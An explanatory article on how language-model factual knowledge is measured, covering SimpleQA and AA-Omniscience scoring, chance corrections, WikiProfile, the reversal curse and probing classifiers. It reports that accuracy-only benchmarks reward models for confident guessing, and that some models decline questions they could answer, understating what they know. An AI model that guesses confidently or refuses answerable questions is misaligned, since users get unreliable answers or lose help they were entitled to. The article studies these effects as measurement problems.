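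It is unclear whether A or B knows more. A may know 430 of the answers and guess the other 570, getting 70 of them (12%) right by luck or from partial knowledge. Then A and B know about the same amount, and they could even be the same model with different instructions. But A may instead know all 500 answers it got right. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because a lucky guess gets full credit and every refusal counts as not knowing the answer.

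Accuracy among attempted questions estimates how likely a model's answer is to be correct when it gives one. It is a poor measure of how much the model knows, because a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 999 would score 100%.

SimpleQA's F-score is a compromise, but it too can reward guessing. Replacing a refusal with an answer adds 1 to the denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. This threshold is lower than the 50% given in the paper that introduced the score. If model B answered the 550 questions it had declined and got 30% of them right, its F-score would rise from 59.3% to 59.5%, despite 385 more wrong answers.

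A penalty for wrong answers closes this loophole, but it makes the score depend on caution as well as knowledge. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-4o led by 9.3 points on accuracy and 3.4 on the F-score. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Claude would have led, with −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6.

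Testers cannot reliably identify guesses from the wording of the replies. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so discarding every hedged answer would remove many right answers and leave most of the wrong ones. Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is more informative. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, answers given with higher confidence were more often right, although the models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

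### Correcting for chance in multiple choice

The correction for lucky guesses in repeated sampling also works for multiple choice, where the number of options sets the odds. If a model knows a share *K* of the answers and picks at random among *m* options for the rest, its accuracy *s* will be about *K* + (1 − *K*)/*m*, which gives

*K* = (*s* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

An accuracy of 70% with four options therefore corresponds to knowledge of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, of the answers. With ten options, it corresponds to 67%.

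This correction is equivalent to subtracting 1/(*m* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, so a random guess gains nothing on average. With four options, the model in the example gets 70 points per 100 questions for its right answers and loses a third of a point for each of its 30 wrong ones, which again leaves 60.

The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. The corrected score is too high if the model can rule out some wrong options when it doesn't know the answer. For example, if it can always rule out two of the four, it guesses right half the time, and 70% accuracy means it knows only 40% of the answers. The corrected score can also be too low if a wrong option is especially tempting.

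### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring by accuracy alone also affects how models behave. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average and a refusal earns zero, so refusing never scores better on average than guessing, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale might still rate an honest refusal below a fair answer containing invented details.

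Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday cannot work it out. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often a base model, which has only been pretrained, will give a false answer. The limit is roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appeared only once, the base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. This assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning roughly that they match how often statements are true. Post-training could then teach the model to decline instead of guessing, but the researchers think this is difficult while developers compare models by accuracy.

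Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined the question if they weren't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

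The experiment shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how strongly it has shaped the models people use. Some developers have evidently accepted lower accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, and almost any guessing would have raised its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The question would include an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p*, then an answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average. This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*), so a threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. The American SAT and GRE similarly once deducted points for wrong answers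 and stated this in their instructions.

If the prompt states the scoring rule, a tester can vary the penalty for wrong answers. A model that declines more questions as the penalty rises, and guesses freely when there is none, shows that it can control its caution. Without a stated rule, the model has to infer how cautious the tester wants it to be.

### The AA-Omniscience index

Artificial Analysis cites this argument and uses a penalty in AA-Omniscience. Its index is

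100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N*

where *N* includes the partially correct replies, which neither add nor subtract points. The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, so model A would score 0 and model B 41. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. They are less specific than the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose.

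Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, *w*/(*N* − *c*), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It would be 100% for model A and 3.5% for model B. At the test's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, both at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Those figures imply an index of about −10 for GPT-5 and zero for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

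Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at the time, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. No real model came close to that, as even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, but the example shows why the index is not a measure of stored facts. Accuracy alone does not measure them reliably either, because strictly following the instruction to decline when unsure can lower a model's accuracy.

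### Refusals that may hide knowledge

Li does not penalize wrong answers, partly because a penalty can change the model-size estimates derived from the scores by a factor of two or three. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, which puts models that refuse rather than guess at a disadvantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. From the first model to the second, refusals at the fifth of seven obscurity levels rose from 15% to 85%.

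Li concludes that most of the 21.5-point gap reflects refusals if Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor. That condition is plausible but unproven. A company's newer model is unlikely to have lost so much general knowledge and also, for an unrelated reason, to refuse so many more questions. But the two models have different weights, and Sonnet 4 may have declined many questions because it didn't know the answers. Some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers may also have been lucky guesses.

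The refusals on the fifth level cannot account for the whole gap. The overall score is the average of seven levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have scored at most 85 points higher than Sonnet 4 on this one, which would add 12 points to the overall gap. At least nine points must therefore come from other levels. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Half of the original questions on the fifth level were about computer scientists, and these included an instruction to say so if the model did not know the person. Sonnet 4 may have followed that instruction more strictly.

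Similar differences exist between other models. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini didn't answer correctly on the three most obscure levels, they gave a wrong answer rather than refusing 98% to 99% of the time. The small GPT-5 models did so only 3% to 4% of the time. Comparing the accuracy of these two generations would therefore partly measure a difference in how readily they guess.

A forced-answer condition would help to separate the two explanations. The tester would give Sonnet 4 the questions it had declined, tell it to make its best guess, and do the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Sonnet 4 got many more right than chance would explain, it must have declined questions it could answer. If it did no better than chance, the refusals would look more like accurate signs that it lacked the answers.

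Kalai and colleagues' follow-up shows that such an instruction can change a ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-5 mini, but it answered more than three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the prompt explained how the answers would be scored, GPT-5 mini became more accurate than o4-mini. GPT-5 mini's weights were the same in both tests, so its score on the ordinary test had understated what it could recall.

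The wording of the instruction also matters here. Epoch AI compared nine versions on 12 models before choosing one for SimpleQA Verified that describes the exercise as "a guessing game, not a test". Forcing models to answer also means that some correct answers will again be lucky guesses. If model B answered its 550 declined questions and got 200 right, and blind guessing would have produced about 50, the correction for chance would estimate that it knew (200 − 50)/(1 − 50/550), or 165, of them. Adding these to its original 430 right answers would raise the estimate of what B knows from 43% to nearly 60%.

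## Separating missing facts from facts the model fails to recall

Forcing a model to answer can reveal knowledge that its answers would otherwise not show, but it doesn't show whether a wrong answer comes from a missing fact or from a failure to recall a stored one. To tell these cases apart, Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile, which asks about each fact both with and without the passage it came from. They conclude that the strongest models they tested had stored nearly all of the facts but could not reliably recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking.

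### How WikiProfile classifies a fact

One of the facts, from Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money, is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two tasks check whether a model has encoded this fact. The first gives the model the article's text up to the word "bassist" and asks it to continue. The second gives it nearly the same text and then asks for the bassist's name, because a chatbot asked only to continue the passage might write something true but irrelevant.

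Four more questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one more conversationally. The other two reverse the direction and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. Each of the four also has a multiple-choice version, which brings the total to ten tasks per fact.

The model does each task eight times at a temperature of 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade is

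*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

and the model passes if *g* is above 0.5. Refusals and partly correct answers count neither for nor against it. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks, which it always does without thinking. It knows a fact if it passes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues ask these questions once with thinking off and once with it on, and sort the facts into five profiles:

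| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The study leaves out the remaining combination, a fact that the model knows without thinking but does not encode, because it occurred in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

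To find suitable facts, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the opening text of 10,000 Wikipedia pages for names, dates and other items that could serve as answers. It proposed 33,709, and 12,031 passed checks that the answer was unique, stable over time and hard to guess. The researchers reduced these to 5,000, used the same model to write questions for them, and used web search to find questions with more than one answer. They removed any fact that had even one bad question. After they manually checked the facts that four strong models had trouble with, 2,150 facts remained.

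Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, graded the answers and was also one of the 13 models tested. This overlap seems to have had little effect on the grading, since a grader based on GPT-5 gave the same grade on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.

### What the models encode and recall

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
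|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, that share fell to 11% to 12%. Calderon and colleagues expect future improvements to come less from larger models and more from better use of what models already store.

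The encoding figures apply to facts that models had a good chance of learning, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training text and other websites are most likely to repeat the opening of an article. On the most obscure of Li's seven levels, which includes questions about minor rivers and little-cited researchers, the best models answered only 22% to 28% correctly. Li's questions come without a passage, so they cannot show how many of the facts the models failed to give were nevertheless stored.

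Calderon and colleagues also compared four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as size increased, while the share of facts that the model encoded but did not recall directly rose to about 40%. They conclude that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better. Their own figures suggest otherwise if recall is calculated as a share of the facts each model has encoded:

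| Gemma 3 size | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled directly, as a share of encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |

The 1B model had few recall failures mainly because it had stored so few facts. By this measure, both storage and recall improved with size.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

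Calderon and colleagues deliberately made encoding easier to show than knowledge. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. This rule would produce a gap between encoding and knowledge even if the passage made no difference. A model that passed each task or question 90% of the time, independently of the others, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%. GPT-5's actual figures are 95% and 62%.

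Random variation between samples has a similar effect. Suppose a model answers questions about a fact correctly 60% of the time, whatever the task. If passing a task requires at least five correct answers out of eight, the model has a 59% chance of passing each one. It would then have an 84% chance of counting as encoding the fact, but only a 12% chance of counting as knowing it.

Real results are not independent, because a model that gets one question about a fact right is more likely to get the others right too. If it always passed either all six tasks or none, the definitions would create no gap. The truth lies somewhere between these extremes, and the overall percentages cannot show where.

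Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other pass marks. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at 0.99, which requires getting every graded answer to at least one passage task right. The high encoding rates are therefore unlikely to come from lucky samples. At stricter pass marks, recall failures made up an even larger share of errors, as expected under the all-four rule.

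They also compared the original and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But these tests compare overall pass rates, and Faghih and colleagues found that rewording changed the results on many individual questions while barely changing a model's average score. Requiring a pass on both wordings can therefore still lower the share of facts counted as known.

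GPT-5 passed both ordinary questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for about 65%. So about half of its apparent recall failures disappear if the reversed questions don't count. If the two ordinary wordings are equally hard, GPT-5 must have failed each one for between 9% and 17% of encoded facts. Comparing the passage question with the similarly worded ordinary question would most cleanly measure how much the passage helps, since the two differ in little besides the passage.

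Comparing results with and without thinking provides better evidence of recall failure, because the same rule applies to both. GPT-5 knew 62% of the facts without thinking, and thinking added another 22%. Most of these added facts are specific names, dates and numbers that a model could hardly work out from general knowledge, so the weights must already have held many of them. This argument doesn't depend on the passage tasks.

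### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A passage of around 100 words may help a model guess an answer as well as remember it. The researchers tried to prevent guessing when they selected the facts. Their instructions to Gemini rule out "South Africa" as the answer to where in the world Airlink's home city of Johannesburg is. They also rule out "Iran" for a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz. The instructions accept the actor Vincent Price as the answer to who performed the spoken part of Michael Jackson's "Thriller", which requires specific knowledge.

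Some of the accepted examples are easier. In one, the model has to name the chart on which sixteen of an American country singer's singles appeared. The answer is Hot Country Songs, which a model that had never read about him could probably guess. This example comes from a prompt that checks whether the answer is unique. A separate prompt checks difficulty and may have removed similar cases, but a language model made both judgements. Taking eight samples does not rule out guessing either, because a model that strongly favors one guess will repeat it.

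Testers gave Gemma 3 1B the same passages, and it passed at least one task for only 14% of the facts, including some it had presumably stored. Guessing from obvious clues therefore cannot explain an encoding rate of 95%. Larger models can guess better, however, because they have stored more information about which prizes, record labels or cities fit a description. A stronger control would use passages about events after a model's training ended. The model could complete those facts only by guessing, and testers could subtract its success rate from its encoding score.

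Even when the model isn't guessing, some facts counted as encoded may be stored too weakly for it to recall them in answer to any ordinary question. Better post-training might not help with those facts, and the model might have to see them more often in pretraining.

### Rare and popular facts

Calderon and colleagues used page views to compare facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

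| | Rare facts | Popular facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 points |
| Of these, recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
| Of these, recalled with or without thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

Earlier researchers usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to a lack of capacity. Calderon and colleagues argue that current models store most of these facts and mainly have trouble recalling them. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap for 10 of the 13 models.

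Part of this difference also follows from how the two scores are defined. If a model passed each task independently 95% of the time for popular facts and 85% of the time for rare ones, the encoding gap would be 2 points and the knowledge gap 29. Encoding scores near 100% have little room to vary. The three exceptions, Gemma 3 12B, 4B and 1B, encoded far fewer facts, which left more room for a gap.

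The comparison also changes when it uses failure rates, because in relative terms rarity affected encoding more than recall. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an elevenfold difference. Its recall failure rates without thinking were 36.7% and 15.4%, a 2.4-fold difference. Still, most of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro did not know had passed a passage task. Out of 100 rare facts, it failed to encode about 5 or 6 and encoded but did not directly recall about 35.

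### Reversed questions

GPT-5 passed both ordinary questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reversed questions for only 74%. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions. Both scores require passing two questions, so how the scores are defined cannot explain this gap.

The passage tasks have the same answers as the ordinary questions, so counting only encoded facts might favour those questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with all facts and found the same pattern. They also found it when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people. Larger models failed only on the reversed questions for 40% to 50% of the facts they did not know.

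The true gap may be larger, because the details that make a reversed question unambiguous can also serve as clues. One question about which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival includes the detail that Paola Cortellesi directed it. A model could answer by recalling Cortellesi's work, even if it had stored nothing about the premiere.

The models' disadvantage on reversed questions disappeared in multiple choice, where nine of the 13 did better on reversed questions than on ordinary ones and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

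But a model could also pass the multiple-choice version if it can only recall the fact from the band to its founder. When the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed, the options include Love and Money, so the model can recall who founded Love and Money and find that Paterson fits. It can't do this with the open question, which doesn't name the band. A correct multiple-choice answer is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but not that it can recall the band from Paterson's name.

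Thinking might help in the same way, by letting the model suggest bands and check each one. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on ordinary ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

### Training models on invented facts

Researchers using WikiProfile can only infer what a model such as GPT-5 has stored, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what it was trained on. They can avoid this uncertainty by inventing facts and training a model on them. They then know the frequency, wording and order of the facts in the training data, and can change one of these at a time.

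To separate missing facts from facts a model fails to recall, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of 100,000 invented people for *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1, Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023). Each biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

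When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to about 97%. The models had memorised the same facts in both cases and only the variety of the text differed, so that variety must have caused the difference in recall.

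A likely explanation is that a model trained on only one version of the text about a person can learn to predict the person's employer from the preceding sentences, without connecting the employer to the person's name. Such a model would pass a WikiProfile passage task, which supplies those sentences, but fail a direct question. When the wording and order vary across versions, the name is the most reliable clue to the employer.

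This may also explain some of the popularity gap in WikiProfile. Many writers describe a famous person in their own words, while an obscure village may have one Wikipedia article and several copies of it. Allen-Zhu and his co-author also found that giving some people several biographies made facts about people with only one easier to extract. A model that reads varied text about famous people may therefore learn a way of storing facts that also helps with obscure ones. Real training text is messier than these biographies, so the experiment shows that a model can memorise facts without being able to recall them, but it doesn't measure how common this is in chatbots.

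Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this weakness in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which tested whether models trained on a fact in one order could recall it in the other. They fine-tuned models, including versions of GPT-3, on statements about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models often answered correctly when the question followed the order of the training statement but almost never when it reversed that order. For reversed questions, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

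That result suggests that training on one order creates a link in that order only, since even a weak link in the other direction should have made the right name somewhat more probable. The models in WikiProfile may do better because Wikipedia and other sources often state a fact in both orders. Fine-tuning on a small set of statements may also store facts differently from pretraining.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because pages about Tom Cruise may mention his mother while few pages are about her, and because the model may have refused to identify private individuals.

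If the reverse link is missing, adding text that states facts in both orders should help. Thinking can sometimes make up for the missing link, but only if the model happens to come up with the right candidate.

### How much thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues report that in models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and the Gemini models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. In Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, it recovered about 21%. Thinking also made correct answers more consistent across the eight samples in most of the models trained for it, so the improvement did not come only from more varied guesses. In the Gemma models, thinking made correct answers less consistent.

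Thinking recovered a far smaller share of the facts that models had not encoded, between about 5% and 20%. The researchers take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps models recall stored facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, however, the comparison rests on only about 40 unencoded facts. GPT-5 mini provides a better test because it had about 360. Thinking recovered 19% of those, compared with 52% of the facts the model had encoded but not recalled. Some of this difference would be expected even if thinking did not mainly help recall, because a fact that a model misses even with the passage is probably harder in every respect.

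The recovery rates are also somewhat too high as a measure of how much thinking helps. They include facts that a model knew only with thinking, but do not subtract facts that it knew only without thinking. A second run without thinking would also recover some facts by chance, especially those where the model had narrowly failed one of the four questions.

Li found a much smaller effect from thinking. Across 30 pairs of models with and without it, accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points. Thinking helped in 18 pairs, and the changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. GPT-5 gained 0.7 points, from 75.8% to 76.5%.

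Much of the contrast comes from the different denominators. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recovered 64% of the facts it had encoded but not recalled. These recovered facts make up 21.5% of all facts, which is the figure to compare with Li's.

The all-four rule also magnifies small improvements. If thinking raised a model's chance of passing each question from 90% to 96%, and the results were independent, its chance of passing all four would rise from 66% to 85%. Li asks each question only once, so the same improvement would raise the score by about 6 points.

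Li's questions also leave less room for thinking to help. GPT-5 answered about 99% of the questions on the three easiest levels without thinking, and those levels make up three-sevenths of the score. On the hardest level, the models have probably not stored most of the facts. Thinking helped most on the third and fourth levels and not at all on the seventh, which fits the finding that it helps mainly with facts a model has encoded.

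Refusals explain much of the variation between models. They lower a model's score in Li's test but not its grades in WikiProfile. The table shows how thinking changed the results on Li's fifth level. The last column consists mostly of refusals, but it is slightly too high because some answers received half credit.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% → 48% | 8% → 2% | 15% → 50% |
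| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25% → 71% | 1% → 6% | 74% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34% → 84% | 2% → 12% | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-5 | 80% → 83% | 5% → 4% | 15% → 13% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest overall loss of the 30 pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had the largest gains. Thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more likely to decline and the other two much less likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably didn't lose access to more than a third of the facts it could otherwise recall. Opus 4.1 answered about 51 more questions per hundred with thinking and got about 46 of them right, so its refusals without thinking had hidden a great deal of knowledge. These figures don't show whether it needed to think to recall those answers or would have given them without thinking if told to make its best guess.

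Li's settings may also have reduced the average gain. GPT-5 and the newer Gemini models think by default, so Calderon and colleagues set the thinking budget to zero for their comparison. If Li ran the ordinary versions on their default settings, both versions in some pairs were thinking, only in different amounts. That would explain why GPT-5 gained so little in Li's test.

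## Reading knowledge from probabilities and internal states

Letting a model reason before it answers brings out some facts that its direct answers miss. Researchers have also looked for such facts without having the model write more text. Some examine the probabilities of answers the model did not give, and others examine the internal states that produce those probabilities. Both methods give higher estimates of knowledge than ordinary scoring does, but it is hard to show that all of the difference is knowledge.

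### Right answers below the first rank

A model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state may have ranked Olympia second. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat this as a sign that the model has stored the right answer in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*. They asked nine models questions from Head-to-Tail and counted how often one of the *k* most probable tokens matched the answer. For questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, they report that Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and in its top five 57.9% of the time. The 57.9% cannot be an average of their detailed top-five results, which are all lower, at 48.3% for popular subjects, 42.4% for moderately popular ones and 36.9% for obscure ones.

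The matching rule is loose. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Chris" matches Christopher Nolan even though the model might have been about to write Christian Bale.

Five guesses are also fairly likely to include the right answer when there are few plausible answers or when some answers are very common. In LAMA, a model could score 48% by always giving the five most common answers for each relation.

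Under the correction for guessing used in multiple choice, a score of 57.9% corresponds to knowing 53% of the answers if chance alone would produce a hit 10% of the time. If chance would produce a hit 48% of the time, as in LAMA, the same score corresponds to knowing only 19%, barely more than the share of answers that ranked first. The DBpedia questions may have more varied answers than LAMA, which would make chance hits less common. Testers could estimate the effect of chance from the answers to other questions, as with repeated sampling.

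Results for larger *k* suggest that chance accounts for much of the score. With 100 tokens, Llama 3 8B scored 90.5% on popular subjects and 87.1% on obscure ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that popularity has less effect on what models store than on what they express. But loose matching would also produce similar scores for both groups. Qwen2 1.5B scored 70.8% on obscure subjects by this measure, although it answered only 0.6% of the questions about them correctly.

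In a further experiment, the researchers tried to recover answers that the models had withheld. The prompt allowed the reply "unsure", so they removed that word and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue from there. This raised accuracy on the DBpedia questions by 6.7 to 11.8 points for Llama 3 70B, but by only 2.5 to 3.8 points for Llama 3 8B. The method tries only one alternative per question, so it would miss a right answer ranked third or fourth, but the results give little support to the idea that the smaller model could answer half of the questions.

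### How Inside-Out defines hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* avoids some of these problems by comparing complete answers instead of first tokens. Its measure of knowledge, the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, is

K(*q*) = (number of pairs with S(*q*, *a*) > S(*q*, *b*)) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

where *q* is the question, *S* is the scoring function, *a* is any of the right answers in the set *A*, including different wordings, and *b* is any of the plausible wrong ones in the set *B*.

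Here is an invented example with two right answers and three wrong ones to the question of where Oasis played its first show:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | Score from internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Academy | No | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The Boardwalk | Yes | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The Haçienda | No | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| The International | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The Boardwalk club | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 |

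The two correct answers and three wrong answers form six pairs. By probability, "The Boardwalk" ranks above two of the wrong answers and "The Boardwalk club" ranks above none, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. By the internal score, "The Boardwalk" ranks above all three and "The Boardwalk club" ranks above two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. Neither method shows full knowledge, which requires a K of 1.

Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring function external if it uses only token probabilities, and internal if it can also use the model's internal states. They count a model as having hidden knowledge if at least one internal function gives a higher average K than every possible external function, by more than chance would explain. They tested three external functions: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), which is the probability that the model outputs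 "yes" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct.

Their internal function is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The classifier uses the hidden state from after the model has read the question and a proposed answer. To train it, the researchers took 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They hoped this would teach the classifier to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, not just to detect whether the model knows the subject.

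### What the classifier found

The study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 test questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected each model's most likely answer and 1,000 sampled ones. If the right answer was not among them, as happened for 64% of the questions, they added it from the dataset. A larger model from another family judged which answers were right.

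The classifier gave a higher average K than the best external function for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, at which an external score of 0.5 would correspond to an internal score of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well on Llama.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. In 1,000 samples it never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. K was 3/8 by probability and 5/8 by P(True), but the classifier ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones. This counts as full knowledge, although the classifier scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.47 and "Volvo" at 0.08, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.07. If a score of 0.5 had been required to accept an answer, the classifier would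 have rejected all six.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about a sixth of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first when the researchers added it to the sampled answers. Random ranking would rarely do this because there were so many answers to rank. Questions about spouses, for instance, averaged more than 200 different answers each. An answer that the model gave 0.3% of the time would have only a 5% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, so the model must have been very unlikely to give most of these right answers.

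Classifiers of this kind would help chatbot users much less. Choosing the highest-scoring sampled answer raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answers to the samples raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already having the correct answers.

### Whether the classifier learns the task by itself

The classifier may have learned from its labelled examples what right answers tend to look like, instead of reading the answers from the model. It cannot simply have memorised the test facts, because the researchers kept them out of its training data.

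The training set makes this possible. Its right answers all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while its wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. In the test, the added answers again had the dataset's wording and were ranked only against sampled ones, so a classifier that favoured tidy names would rank them highly. One way to check would be to add an answer that is right for a different question, which would be just as tidy but wrong for this one.

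Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a general check for such classifiers. They trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from ELMo's hidden states, then trained them again after giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. Nothing in the language determines the random tags, so a classifier can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, shows how much of the result is more than memorisation:

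| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These results favour small classifiers such as the one in *Inside-Out*, although even a linear classifier learned many random tags. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applied the same idea to geographic facts by shuffling the correct values among the places.

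Control tasks are less useful for *Inside-Out*. Its test questions concern new facts, so a classifier that had memorised random labels would do no better than chance on them. A score above chance would therefore rule out memorisation, but not a learned preference for certain kinds of answer. Belinkov (2021) also points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from single words to whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the basic assumption behind control tasks, that hidden states cannot help a classifier learn random labels.

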